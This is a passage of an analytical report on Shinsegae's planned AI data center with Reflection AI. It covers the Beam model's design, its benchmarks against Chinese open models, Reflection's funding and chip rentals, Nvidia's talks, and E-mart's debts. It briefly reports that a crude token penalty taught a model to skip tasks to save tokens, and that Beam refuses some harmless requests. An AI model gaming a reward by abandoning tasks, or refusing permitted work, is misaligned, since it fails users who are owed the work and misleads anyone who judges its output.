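The valuation then more than tripled before Reflection had released a model. In April 2026 Laskin confirmed a $25 billion valuation, not counting the new money. Press reports put the new money at $2.5 billion and named JPMorgan as the lead investor. That brings the total raised to about $4.6 billion. If Nvidia bought no more shares, its stake shrank to about 9 percent but was worth roughly $2.5 billion on paper.

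Reflection missed its first target of early 2026 for releasing the model, according to FutureSearch. Heath (2026) reported in *Inside Reflection* that in January 2026 Antonoglou still hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" by the end of the year. Unless Reflection gave Shinsegae a private demonstration, Shinsegae signed based on the founders' careers and other investors' confidence.

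### What Beam is

Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5, 2026, and released the weights on October 16. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, keeps running costs down.

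At half a byte per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on four recent GPUs. In Reflection's tests, four GPUs ran 64 agent sessions at once, each at about 51 tokens a second. At that rate, the 57,600 GPUs in a 250-megawatt site of Supermicro's design could run about 920,000 sessions at once, and Rubin GPUs should be able to run more.

Reflection's main selling point is that Beam needs few tokens to finish a task. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) illustrates the savings with two hypothetical models. One costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. The other costs $2 per million but needs only 10,000 tokens, so the same fix costs 2 cents. Using fewer tokens matters even more in a data center with a fixed power supply, because it can complete more tasks per megawatt.

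Reflection got this result by penalizing unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall that a crude penalty backfires because the model learns to save tokens by not solving the task at all. Reflection's remedy was to train Beam on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. In Reflection's tests, Beam first learned to solve the same problems with fewer tokens and then to use extra tokens on harder ones.

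Beam has limits that matter for the Korean plan. It handles only text, so E-mart would need another model to analyze photographs of its shelves. Non-English web pages made up 5 percent of its main training data, and Korean was only part of that. The technical report's main results tables cover programming, science, tool use and long documents, and include no tests in Korean. The partners' plan to tune models to the Korean language therefore looks necessary, and nobody outside the company knows how much work it will take.

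Public agencies might also find Beam overcautious. In Reflection's own safety tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9 percent of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying Reflection. A Korean cloud business could therefore sell access to Beam without a separate agreement. Meta set stricter terms for Muse Spark Open, a larger open-weight model it released a day before the Beam weights came out. According to Marshall, a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to that model.

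### How Beam compares with the Chinese models

Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection meant Beam to compete with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By Reflection's own figures, Beam roughly matched it. Beam scored 80.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the scores were 43.3 and 44.0. Beam did much better on a test of business workflows, scoring 39.3 against 26.2, and it beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on most of the tests they both took.

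But Z.ai already had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which scored 61.0 on DeepSWE. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 68.0, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.2. Reflection concedes in its technical report that the best open models are ahead of Beam in raw capability.

Independent tests put it further behind. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, among them office work, programming, science and factual knowledge, into a single index. These were the scores of some leading open-weight models in late November 2026:

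| Model | Developer | Parameters (used per token) | Index | Minutes per task | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 | 38.2 | 31 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion (50 billion) | 35 | 14.1 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 | 14.2 | 163 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 | 30.1 | 66 |
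| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 | 23.6 | 106 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 26 | 20.0 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion (all) | 20 | 29.3 | 63 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 501 billion (23 billion) | 18 | 1.9 | 295 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 120 billion (12 billion) | 14 | 4.4 | 310 |

Beam ranked eleventh of the twelve open-weight models on the full list, tied with one other. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored slightly higher with about a twentieth as many parameters. Beam also trails Inkling 2 Small, an American model of about the same size, so a Korean customer that wants an American open-weight model for political or security reasons has a stronger option.

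Beam does have a large lead in speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which includes closed models, ranks it third for shortest time per task, behind only two OpenAI models on low-effort settings. The table also allows a rough check of Reflection's claim that Beam uses three to four times less computing than many models of its class. If the models spend nearly all their time producing tokens, Beam uses about 34,000 per task and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 139,000. DeepSeek's model uses fewer parameters for each token, but Beam would still need only about a third as much computing per task, which fits the claim fairly well.

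These figures cover attempted tasks, solved or not, and some of Beam's brevity may come from stopping early on problems that slower models go on to solve. A company that wants to sort customer messages or summarize contracts may still prefer a quick, cheap model, but one that wants an agent to do a programmer's work for a day would probably choose one of the other models.

The partners could also download Kimi or DeepSeek and offer them at the data center alongside Reflection's models, though using Chinese models would somewhat undermine a project that both partners and Washington present as American AI. So Beam's weakness would not leave the GPUs idle, but it does reduce what Reflection adds to the partnership.

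Reflection may catch up. Beam is its first model, and according to the technical report, Beam's scores were still rising with more reinforcement learning when training ended. But the Chinese companies release new versions every few months. FutureSearch estimates a 5 percent chance that a Reflection model will lead the open-weight rankings at any time before 2028.

### Earning money from free weights

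Reflection gives its model weights away, so it has to sell something else. Most customers own too few GPUs to run a model like Beam, so Reflection can charge to host it. It can also charge to adapt the model to a customer's documents and tasks, or to install and maintain it on the customer's own machines. Laskin has said that revenue will come from large companies that build on Reflection's models and from governments that want sovereign AI.

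Free weights can also help a model reach more users than its developer can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights within days. A developer that cannot serve all its customers loses little when other companies serve the rest, and some of those users may later pay it for support or a newer version.

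Publishing Beam's weights also lets anyone compete with Reflection in hosting the model. The American cloud companies Baseten, Together AI and CoreWeave already do. Naver or SK could offer Beam to Korean customers without paying Reflection or Shinsegae. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection published its post-training recipes along with the weights, so others can do much of the adaptation too. Reflection has not released its full training data or the complete pretraining process. Its advantages are therefore its engineers, who know the model best, and its ability to make the next one.

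This helps explain why Reflection wants a share in a data center. Turing Post cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that customers will spend $80 billion on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026. It expects most early spending on sovereign AI to go to infrastructure and deployment rather than to companies that only make models. A joint venture that owns or runs a 250-megawatt data center would let Reflection earn money from infrastructure too.

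Reflection's business is still mostly a plan. When it released the weights, its own hosting service was in a free public test, and the company had not set a price for it. Turing Post warned in March that government contracts are slow and irregular, which is a problem for a company with large monthly bills.

### Rented chips

Most of those bills are for computing. On June 22, 2026, Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center for up to $6.3 billion through 2029, or roughly $150 million a month. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Reflection could lose access to the chips before 2029. In July, Reflection signed a second deal, worth about $1 billion, for Nvidia's newest chips with the cloud company Nebius, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with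 Nebius*. It also rents ordinary processors from Google and Amazon to run the practice tasks used to train its models.

Reflection now has experience running large GPU clusters. It used 6,144 GPUs for Beam's main training run, which lasted 22 days, and about 10,500 for the four weeks of reinforcement learning. At 120 kilowatts per rack, 10,500 GPUs draw about 18 megawatts. A full 250-megawatt site would have more than five times as many GPUs. Even if they were no faster than the ones Reflection used, they could repeat the main training run in less than two and a half days.

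Reflection had to restart the main training run 103 times. Training usually resumed within ten minutes but took most of an hour to get back to full speed. Only 77 percent of the run's time went into work that counted toward the finished model, though this rose to 92 percent in the last stretch, after engineers fixed a series of problems. Those are respectable figures for a young company, and Reflection is unusually frank about them in its technical report.

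The experience does not cover everything the Korean project needs. Reflection ran its own training jobs, with engineers on call, and could accept an hour's delay, but paying customers will expect a service that hardly ever stops. Reflection also has not announced a site of its own. At Colossus 2, SpaceX is responsible for the building, power and cooling, as Shinsegae would be in South Korea.

Reflection could not buy the Korean GPUs with its own money. If the finished project costs at least 14 trillion won and the computers account for three-quarters of that, they will cost about $7 billion. Reflection has raised $4.6 billion in total and has already spent part of it. The joint venture would therefore have to borrow, Shinsegae would have to pay, or Nvidia would have to help.

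### Nvidia's talks with Reflection

On October 10, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the talks were early and could still fail. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026) lists Nvidia's options as supplying more chips, increasing its stake, buying the whole company, or hiring the staff and licensing the technology, known as an "acqui-hire". Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power.

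The Financial Times reported that an agreement could come within weeks, but none had emerged by the end of November. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage on November 30.

More money or chips from Nvidia would probably suit the Korean project best. Reflection would remain a separate company with its own reasons to build in South Korea, and Nvidia, its largest supplier, would have more at stake in its success. But Reflection might use the new chips to train its next model in the United States, which would not directly help Shinsegae.

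An acqui-hire would be the most dangerous outcome. Nvidia would get the engineers, and the company that signed the MOU might have few people left to design a data center or improve its models. The license would let Shinsegae keep using Beam, but Beam would soon be out of date. Nvidia would have no duty to carry out the MOU. Acqui-hires appeal to buyers because they can avoid a long antitrust review, although that advantage may be shrinking. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip startup Groq, and the US Justice Department is investigating whether it did so to escape review.

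If Nvidia bought Reflection, the project would gain a partner that could easily afford the GPUs. But Nvidia might not want the project. It already supports Naver's AI factory in Sejong, which will compete for many of the same customers, and it sells chips to cloud companies that may resent a supplier running a rival service. The price could also be an obstacle, since Reflection's last valuation was more than twice the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed in September to pay for Hugging Face. A review of the purchase could take months, and Reflection might hesitate to sign a joint venture this large in the meantime.

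At $150 million a month, rent to SpaceX alone would use up the $2.5 billion from Reflection's last funding round in about 17 months, or around the end of 2027. Without any deal, Reflection will need to raise more money before the Korean site is likely to earn anything, unless its income grows quickly.

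## Why does a retail group want an AI data center?

Shinsegae says it is building the data center to earn new revenue by selling cloud services to Korean companies and public agencies, and to use AI in its own shops, warehouses and apps. Even by a generous estimate, its own operations would use less than a tenth of the planned 250 megawatts. The rest would be for outside customers, so the plan makes sense only if Shinsegae can become a cloud company.

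### From one department store to two groups

Shinsegae began as a department store that the Japanese retailer Mitsukoshi opened in central Seoul in 1930. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, bought it in 1963 and renamed it Shinsegae, which means "new world." The business began to separate from Samsung in 1991 under Lee's youngest daughter, Lee Myung-hee, and opened its first E-mart hypermarket in 1993.

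The family has since divided the business again. E-mart became a separate listed company in 2011, and in October 2024 the group announced it would split in two. Lee Myung-hee's son, Chung Yong-jin, runs the E-mart side and owns 28.85 percent of E-mart, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae chief disgraced by scrapped OpenAI partnership, delayed merger of affiliates* (2026). His side includes the Traders warehouse stores, Starbucks' Korean cafes, the online marketplace Gmarket, the developer Shinsegae Property and the IT company Shinsegae I&C. His sister, Chung Yoo-kyung, runs the department stores and the duty-free and fashion businesses.

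The data center is Chung Yong-jin's project. Shinsegae announced it in the name of the whole group, but the department stores belong to a different listed company with its own shareholders, so he cannot simply draw on their profits. Edaily reported that the department store company is working with academic researchers on its own "AI Sales Agent," due in early 2027, to help buyers and store managers choose products and plan promotions.

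### Slow growth in the shops

E-mart's revenue fell 0.2 percent in 2025, to 28.97 trillion won, according to BizHanKook. Operating profit rose almost sevenfold to 322.5 billion won, but from a very low base, and was still only about 1.1 percent of sales.

Much of the growth in Korean retail has gone to Coupang, an online retailer known for overnight delivery from its own warehouses. Coupang overtook E-mart in annual revenue in 2023 and reported about 41.3 trillion won for 2024, compared with E-mart's 29 trillion. E-mart also had its first annual operating loss in 2023, although this was largely due to its construction subsidiary, Shinsegae E&C.

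E-mart has spent heavily to catch up online. It bought Gmarket's parent from eBay in 2021, and in October 2026 it committed another 287 billion won to make Gmarket more competitive, according to Edaily's *이마트, G마켓 경쟁력 강화 위해 2870억원 출자* (2026).

Its physical stores are doing better than this might suggest. E-mart added a library, play areas and restaurants to its store in Jukjeon, south of Seoul. Sales there rose 28 percent from 2023 to 2025 and visits rose 22 percent, according to *신세계그룹이 '정용진 색깔'로 '오프라인 부활' 시도한다* (안, 2026). The store is now E-mart's top hypermarket by sales. Traders passed 1 trillion won in quarterly sales for the first time in the third quarter of 2025.

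So Chung needs a business that can grow faster than Korean grocery spending, though he does not need a data center to save E-mart. Financial News' *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae* (2026) similarly argues that the group had concluded its existing business model was near its limits. That explains why Shinsegae wants a new business, but not why the business should be an AI data center.

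### Selling AI to other companies

Shinsegae wants to become one of South Korea's leading AI cloud providers. Digital Today suggested that strict security requirements make banks, hospitals and public agencies likely customers for Reflection's open-weight models.

The cloud service does not exist yet. A month after signing the MOU, the partners still planned to hold workshops with Shinsegae's executives to work out the data center's business model, Digital Today reported. It also reported a target of starting construction before 2030, so the first customers may be several years away.

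Selling AI services would also differ from how most Korean data centers make money. According to 서, they have so far earned their income mainly by renting space to tenants who install their own equipment. Rental revenue is modest but predictable. A cloud company also owns or leases the GPUs, so it can charge much more, but it loses money quickly if they sit idle or newer chips make them obsolete.

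Shinsegae and Reflection's joint venture would have to earn roughly 2.3 trillion won a year just to recover the investment, which is about 8 percent of E-mart's revenue. This assumes the site costs 14 trillion won, with three-quarters spent on computers that last five years and the rest on a building and equipment that last twenty. With 57,600 GPUs, the venture would have to charge about 4,500 won ($3) per GPU per hour if customers rented every GPU around the clock, or $6 if they rented half of them. Electricity, staff and interest would be extra.

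There is demand for AI in South Korea. In June 2026 Samsung Group announced that it would bring AI into the work of all its affiliates, according to Samil PwC. But Samsung has its own IT company, Samsung SDS, which is building data centers. Other large conglomerates also have IT affiliates and are unlikely to send much of their work to a retailer. Shinsegae would have to rely more on midsize companies, banks, hospitals and the state, and compete with Naver and the telecoms companies for those customers.

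Security-minded customers may be harder to win than Shinsegae expects. A bank that worries about its data can download an open-weight model and run it on a few machines in its own building. It would choose Shinsegae's cloud only if it found the cloud cheaper or easier and trusted a retailer and an American startup with its files.

The government could be the most valuable customer, because a large public contract would help the joint venture borrow. Chung and Laskin met Prime Minister Kim Min-seok in Seoul on March 24, eight days after the signing, but the partners have not announced a government order. Only about 12 percent of the AI data center capacity announced in South Korea has specific, confirmed demand, so Shinsegae can't assume it will find customers once the data center is built.

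### AI in the shops

Shinsegae already uses AI without Reflection's data center. As 윤 (2026) reported in *'리테일 AI' 첫발 뗀 이마트 vs 롯데마트…주도권은 누구 손에*, a chatbot handles at least half of customer complaints at all E-mart and Traders stores. Another system compares sales with the stock on the shelves and calculates how much to discount fresh food before it spoils. E-mart uses it for seafood in 129 stores and for prepared food in 99, and was considering extending it to meat, vegetables and packaged goods. At the end of April, 58 stores had 923 cameras between them to spot unscanned items and other mistakes at the checkout.

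E-mart's office staff have AI agents too. Some answer questions about company rules or book meeting rooms, and others take over repetitive work from buyers, according to 구 (2026) in *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI 승부수*.

The plan with Reflection is more ambitious. In April the companies named six uses for AI: finding products, ordering them, setting prices, logistics, inventory and customer management. E-mart is to adopt it first. Because its margins are so thin, even small savings would matter. If better forecasts had saved E-mart 1 won on every 1,000 won of sales, its 2025 operating profit would have been about 9 percent higher. But the companies have not published any results, and in September the six uses were still described as goals.

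Shinsegae also wants a shopping agent that recommends products and handles everything from payment to delivery. It first planned to build one with OpenAI. Under a memorandum of understanding dated April 6, the E-mart app would have had an agent using OpenAI's technology by the end of 2026, and customers would have been able to search, pay and arrange delivery through AI by 2027. Shinsegae dropped the partnership 11 days after the memorandum because it overlapped with Reflection's work.

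The evidence for shopping agents is mixed. The food company Dongwon F&B analyzed about 12 million visits to its online shop between May and October 2026. Customers bought something in 16.2 percent of the visits in which they used its AI assistant, 10.8 times the rate for other visits, according to *'AI 점원' 쓰니 구매전환율 10.8배…동원F&B, 자사몰 경쟁력 키운다* (윤, 2026). The comparison probably exaggerates the assistant's effect, since people who ask for help finding a product often already plan to buy one. A fair test would offer the assistant to a random half of visitors and compare total sales between the two halves.

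OpenAI scaled back the feature that let customers pay inside ChatGPT and moved checkout to retailers' own apps and websites, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. The change could suit E-mart, which has its own app and would rather not hand its customers to a chatbot company. It could also mean that shoppers don't much want an agent to buy things for them.

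Even if all these uses succeed, they won't need much of the data center. Shinsegae has not published an estimate, but the speed of Reflection's Beam model allows a rough one. In Reflection's tests, one GPU produced about 816 tokens a second across 16 simultaneous sessions. The table combines that speed with the 4.3 kilowatts per GPU in Supermicro's design and deliberately high assumptions about use.

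| Use | Assumption | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | 5 million visits a day, 10,000 tokens each, with peaks at three times the average | 2,100 | 9 MW |
| Staff agents | 20,000 running at once | 1,250 | 5 MW |
| Checkout cameras | One GPU for each of the 923 cameras | 923 | 4 MW |
| Total | | About 4,300 | About 18 MW |

Five million visits a day is more than 75 times the traffic in Dongwon's study, and a checkout camera needs far less than a whole data center GPU. Even with these high assumptions, the total is less than 8 percent of 250 megawatts. Forecasting and pricing would add little, because the usual methods need much less computing power than large language models. E-mart could rent this much computing power from a cloud company and avoid the risk of building a data center.

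### What Shinsegae brings

Shinsegae's most useful skill for this project is property development. Shinsegae Property, which Chung has personally led since June, builds the Starfield shopping malls. It has experience assembling large plots, negotiating with local governments and bringing in outside investors. Developing a data center requires the same work, though a data center needs far more electricity than a mall. The group also has a construction company, Shinsegae E&C, but its recent losses make it a doubtful asset.

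Shinsegae I&C is the closest thing the group has to a cloud company. Shinsegae I&C (2023) listed a data center among its sites in its sustainability report for 2022, so the group has some experience running one. In February 2026, the company launched Sparos One, a subscription private cloud service for companies that want to build AI systems. A private cloud is computing reserved for a single customer. In 2025, the company had announced AI Hub, which gives employees access to several language models for their work.

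BizHanKook counts this as evidence that the data center extends the group's existing business, which is partly true. Shinsegae I&C knows how to sell and support IT services for Korean companies, and Reflection has little experience of either. But Shinsegae I&C has no known experience with anything like 800 liquid-cooled GPU racks, so the joint venture would need to get those skills from Reflection or hire people who have them.

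Investors quickly came to expect that Shinsegae I&C would benefit from the project, although nobody had defined its share of the work. Its shares rose 30 percent on March 17, the most the Korean stock exchange allows in a day. They were up another 23.67 percent early the next morning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23%*, for a combined gain of about 60 percent.

The group's customer data could also help, mainly in its own shops. E-mart's purchase records can improve a shopping agent or a sales forecast, but they are of little use to a hospital that wants to rent GPUs.

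### A partner that is also a shareholder

Chung had other links to Silicon Valley when Laskin visited him in Florida in December 2025. Chung was in the United States to meet business leaders and had already attended a Christmas dinner given by Vice President JD Vance. He also chairs Pacific Alliance Ventures (PAV), E-mart's American venture capital company, which owns shares in Reflection.

E-mart's American retail holding company set up PAV in 2024, and E-mart took direct ownership of PAV's parent company in January 2026. About 20 of PAV's 25 portfolio companies work in AI or related fields, as 김 and 강 (2026) reported in *이마트 VC 투자 80%가 AI…정용진의 빨라지는 투자시계*. In June 2026, PAV invested in Prometheus, which Amazon founder Jeff Bezos started with former Google executive Vik Bajaj. Prometheus develops AI to automate the design and manufacture of complex products such as cars and aircraft. It raised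 $12 billion that month at a valuation of $41 billion, as No (2026) reported in *Shinsegae backs Bezos' Prometheus amid AI investment spree*. PAV used its own capital and money from a fund it manages for the investment, but Shinsegae did not disclose the amount.

A group official told No that Shinsegae invests in AI companies early to find ones that could help its businesses and to build its own AI capabilities. Reflection fits that description. A small investment gives a retailer a reason to meet a startup's founders and learn what they are building.

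김 and 강 do not give the size or date of PAV's stake in Reflection. If PAV bought before April, when Reflection's valuation jumped from $8 billion to $25 billion, its shares have roughly tripled in value on paper, and Shinsegae may already have had a financial interest in Reflection when it signed the MOU. If PAV bought later, it paid a much higher price for shares in a company Shinsegae had already chosen as a partner.

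As a partner in the joint venture, Shinsegae should want Reflection to charge as little as possible, but as a shareholder it gains when Reflection earns more. This conflict is probably small. If PAV owned 1 percent of Reflection and the joint venture overpaid Reflection by 100 billion won, PAV's shares might gain 1 billion won, or 10 billion if investors valued Reflection at ten times its revenue. Shinsegae would still be much better off with a lower price.

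The choice of partner is a bigger concern. Chung chairs the company that invested in Reflection and also leads the group that chose Reflection over OpenAI. If Reflection's models fall further behind, Chung would have to admit that both decisions were mistakes in order to drop them. Other shareholders own about 71 percent of E-mart, so they would bear most of its losses. Minority investors in Shinsegae Food, another group company, have already objected to Chung's plans, protesting that E-mart was offering too little for their shares.

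PAV has some protection if Reflection disappoints, because it also holds shares in Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling 2 Small model outscored Beam. If Nvidia buys Reflection, PAV could make a profit even if nobody builds the data center. E-mart would then have made money on its investment but still have no new business in South Korea.

### Does the project suit the company?

Supporters see the data center and the shops as parts of one business. 안 argues that the group could apply the AI it would run in the data center to E-mart's customer, product and purchase data. 김 and 강 compare Shinsegae with foreign retailers investing in AI, including Amazon, Walmart and France's Carrefour.

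Other retailers are weak precedents for Shinsegae's plan. Walmart uses AI-driven robots in its warehouses and is introducing agents for shoppers and its own merchandising staff, and Carrefour set up an 80-million-euro venture fund, but neither has made selling AI computing power a main business. Amazon did build a huge cloud business, but it was already a technology company with its own software engineers and data centers.

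A closer precedent is the German Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and is building an 11-billion-euro data center in Lübbenau, south of Berlin. But Schwarz developed its cloud service, Stackit, for its own companies before selling it to others, so it had a working service and a large in-house customer before it committed to a site of that size. Shinsegae would have to build the data center and most of the cloud business at the same time.

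A retailer can benefit from AI at much lower risk, without having to find customers for hundreds of megawatts of computing power. Shinsegae's main Korean rival, Lotte, has concentrated on using AI throughout its existing companies, according to 구. Lotte's drinks company cut its research on potential foreign buyers from more than 50 hours to about three. In August, Lotte Mart opened an online grocery warehouse in Busan with robots and AI demand forecasting from the British company Ocado, 윤 reported.

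Critics also doubt Shinsegae's judgment. When the group abandoned OpenAI, The Korea Times reported growing criticism of its hasty decisions and inadequate technical review. Lim Young-lock, who had signed the OpenAI agreement, lost his post as the group's chief strategy officer soon afterward. Shinsegae said it wanted him to focus on property projects, but many observers saw his removal as punishment. The group left the position vacant and put its strategy office under Chung.

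Dropping OpenAI may still have been sensible, since two partners building similar shopping systems would have wasted money. But Shinsegae could have spotted the overlap before April 6. It had signed with Reflection three weeks earlier and had been discussing AI agents for its shops with Laskin since December. A company can recover from a canceled software partnership in a few weeks, but backing out of a half-built data center would be much harder.

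## Can Shinsegae pay for it?

Shinsegae can't pay for the data center out of its own earnings. A complete 250-megawatt site would probably cost at least 14 trillion won, which is 43 times the 2025 operating profit of E-mart, the core of Chung's side of the group. But few companies pay for large data centers that way. If lenders and outside investors supplied most of the money, Shinsegae might need to put in less than 1 trillion won. The lenders and investors would want the data center to have paying customers or a guarantee, and E-mart's companies have already given a lot of guarantees.

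### E-mart's profits and debts

E-mart had an operating profit of 46.1 billion won on sales of 7.49 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to Edaily's *이마트, 3분기 영업익 461억원* (2026), which cites the company's November 11 filing. That is a margin of 0.6 percent. The shops did much better than the group as a whole. E-mart's operating profit without subsidiaries was 166 billion won, up 46 percent from a year earlier, according to *이마트, 3분기 별도 영업익 1660억 전년 동기比 46%↑* (선, 2026). Weak results at the subsidiaries offset most of that profit. One of them, SCK Company, which runs Starbucks in South Korea, had a net loss of 25.1 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, after a net profit of 110.7 billion won in the same period of 2025, according to iNews24.

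Operating profit understates the cash coming in, because accountants subtract the declining value of buildings and equipment, which costs no cash that year. Adding that amount back gives EBITDA, which for E-mart was 1.81 trillion won in 2025. E-mart can't spend all of that on new projects, since it also has to pay interest and taxes and maintain its stores.

Its debts are large and growing. On October 7, NICE Investors Service, a Korean credit rating agency, estimated how two recent investments would change them if E-mart borrowed all the money. 김 (2026) reported the figures in *이마트, 美콘텐츠 베팅에 1.36조…SSG까지 두달 새 2.2조 썼다*:

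| | End of June 2026 | After the two investments |
|---|---|---|
| Total borrowings | 12.76 trillion won | 14.95 trillion won |
| Borrowings minus cash | 9.87 trillion won | 12.06 trillion won |
| Liabilities as a share of equity | 133.7% | 155.7% |
| Borrowings as a share of assets | 34.6% | 39.0% |

NICE analyst Song Young-jin said E-mart had invested too much in too short a time for the cash it generates, referring to two investments other than the data center. Song expected the investments to take a while to raise profits, and E-mart's debt burden to stay heavier than in the past until then.

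NICE still rated E-mart AA-, the fourth-highest grade on its scale, with a stable outlook. It would consider a downgrade if borrowings stayed above 50 percent of assets. E-mart could borrow about 8.4 trillion won more before crossing that threshold, provided it spent the money on assets that kept their value. But interest would become a problem well before that point. At an assumed rate of 4 percent, that much new debt would cost about 340 billion won a year, more than E-mart's operating profit in 2025.

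### Where the money is already going

In the first of the two investments in NICE's estimate, a US subsidiary of E-mart put $1 billion into a fund that will buy new shares issued in the merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. In the second, E-mart bought the shares that financial investors held in SSG.com, the group's online retailer. Chung's companies made several other commitments in 2026.

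| Commitment | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels and residences with the US developer OKO Group | July | $500 million, for the whole venture |
| SSG.com shares | August | 827.5 billion won |
| Paramount and Warner shares | By early October | 1,359.6 billion won |
| Gmarket | October | 287 billion won |
| Shinsegae E&C, the construction subsidiary | During 2026 | 500 billion won, of which 240 billion in cash |

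Even without the hotels, the cash in this table totals 2.7 trillion won, one and a half times E-mart's 2025 EBITDA. The hotel venture belongs to Shinsegae Property, and No gives only its total size. If Shinsegae supplies half, its share is about 340 billion won at roughly 1,360 won to the dollar, the exchange rate E-mart used for the Hollywood purchase.

In November the Korean press began to ask how Chung would pay for all this. 선 reported that the group was trying to raise 1 trillion won of a 1.4-trillion-won investment from outside, and pointed to the burden of repaying it. The size matches the Hollywood deal. It also reported that E-mart had four times the sales of the Shinsegae department store company over nine months but only a third of its operating profit. The separation of the two businesses is nearly complete, so Chung can't draw on the department store company's profits.

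A few days later, Kim described Chung's "12-trillion-won bet" on AI, content and hotels as a test of E-mart's funding. The total is less alarming than it sounds because it seems to include the entire cost of the data center, much of which would come from lenders and partners. Subtracting the Hollywood stake and the full $500 million for hotels leaves almost exactly 10 trillion won, the estimate Korean newspapers gave for the data center in March.

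Shinsegae has publicly justified the spending by what it expects to earn. E-mart plans to use Paramount's and Warner's films and shows to draw visitors to its Starfield malls and a planned theme park in Hwaseong, and may link streaming subscriptions to its shopping membership. The group expects the data center to bring in cloud revenue and help it run its shops better. None of this explains how Shinsegae will fund the spending. Its most relevant statement is that it will add data center capacity in steps, which would at least spread the cost over several years.

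Selling new E-mart shares would be a painful way to raise the money. In early December E-mart's shares traded at only 0.17 times the book value of its net assets, iNews24 reported. NICE's ratios imply total equity of about 15.8 trillion won, so E-mart's market value was less than 3 trillion won. Raising 2 trillion won would increase the number of shares by about three-quarters and cut Chung's stake from 28.85 percent to about 17 percent, unless he bought some of the new shares.

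### How companies finance large data centers

The usual first step is to borrow through a separate project company, such as the joint venture that Shinsegae and Reflection plan. If the project fails, the lenders can seize the building, the equipment and the income from customers, but in principle they can't pursue the owners for any remaining debt. The owners fund part of the cost with equity, which lenders want because it absorbs the first losses.

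Banks lend mainly against contracts. A data center full of specialized equipment is hard to sell without tenants, while a ten-year lease signed by a financially strong company produces predictable payments. A bank will lend more, and at a lower interest rate, if customers have reserved more of the capacity before construction starts.

Chips often need separate financing because they lose value much faster than buildings. A lender may let a building loan run for 15 years or more but want a GPU loan repaid within about five. The operator can lease the GPUs instead, but then it owes rent whether or not customers are using them.

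Infrastructure funds, which invest money from pension funds, insurers and governments, can supply equity or buy the assets outright. Plenty of this money is available. Samsung alone committed $1 billion to a $10 billion AI infrastructure platform run by the American investment firm KKR, as 김 (2026) reported in *삼성, KKR 100억弗 'AI 인프라 플랫폼' 합류..왜?*.

Shinsegae already uses project companies for its malls, and its experience shows that they rarely protect their owners completely. Separate companies are developing sites in Cheongna, Changwon and the Cheongdam district of Seoul, and most of their debt does not appear in E-mart's accounts. But Shinsegae E&C has promised the lenders that it will finish the buildings on time. According to iNews24, its maximum liability for damages rose from 271.9 billion won at the end of 2025 to 1.28 trillion won at the end of September 2026. Shinsegae Property has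 also promised to buy up to 405.5 billion won of the projects' loans from the lenders under certain conditions. Both companies' expected losses may be smaller than these maximums.

Lenders to a data center would probably ask for a similar promise from the builder. Shinsegae E&C would be a poor choice to give it, because it lost 191.8 billion won in the first nine months of 2026 and its liabilities at the end of 2025 were almost five times its equity. E-mart has also agreed to lend money if needed to cover payments on 650 billion won of the builder's bonds. Park Jong-dae, an analyst at Hana Securities, told investors that the size of the builder's operating losses was hard to gauge. A bank would put more value on a promise from a stronger contractor, though that contractor might charge more for the work.

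### Naver's deal with Brookfield

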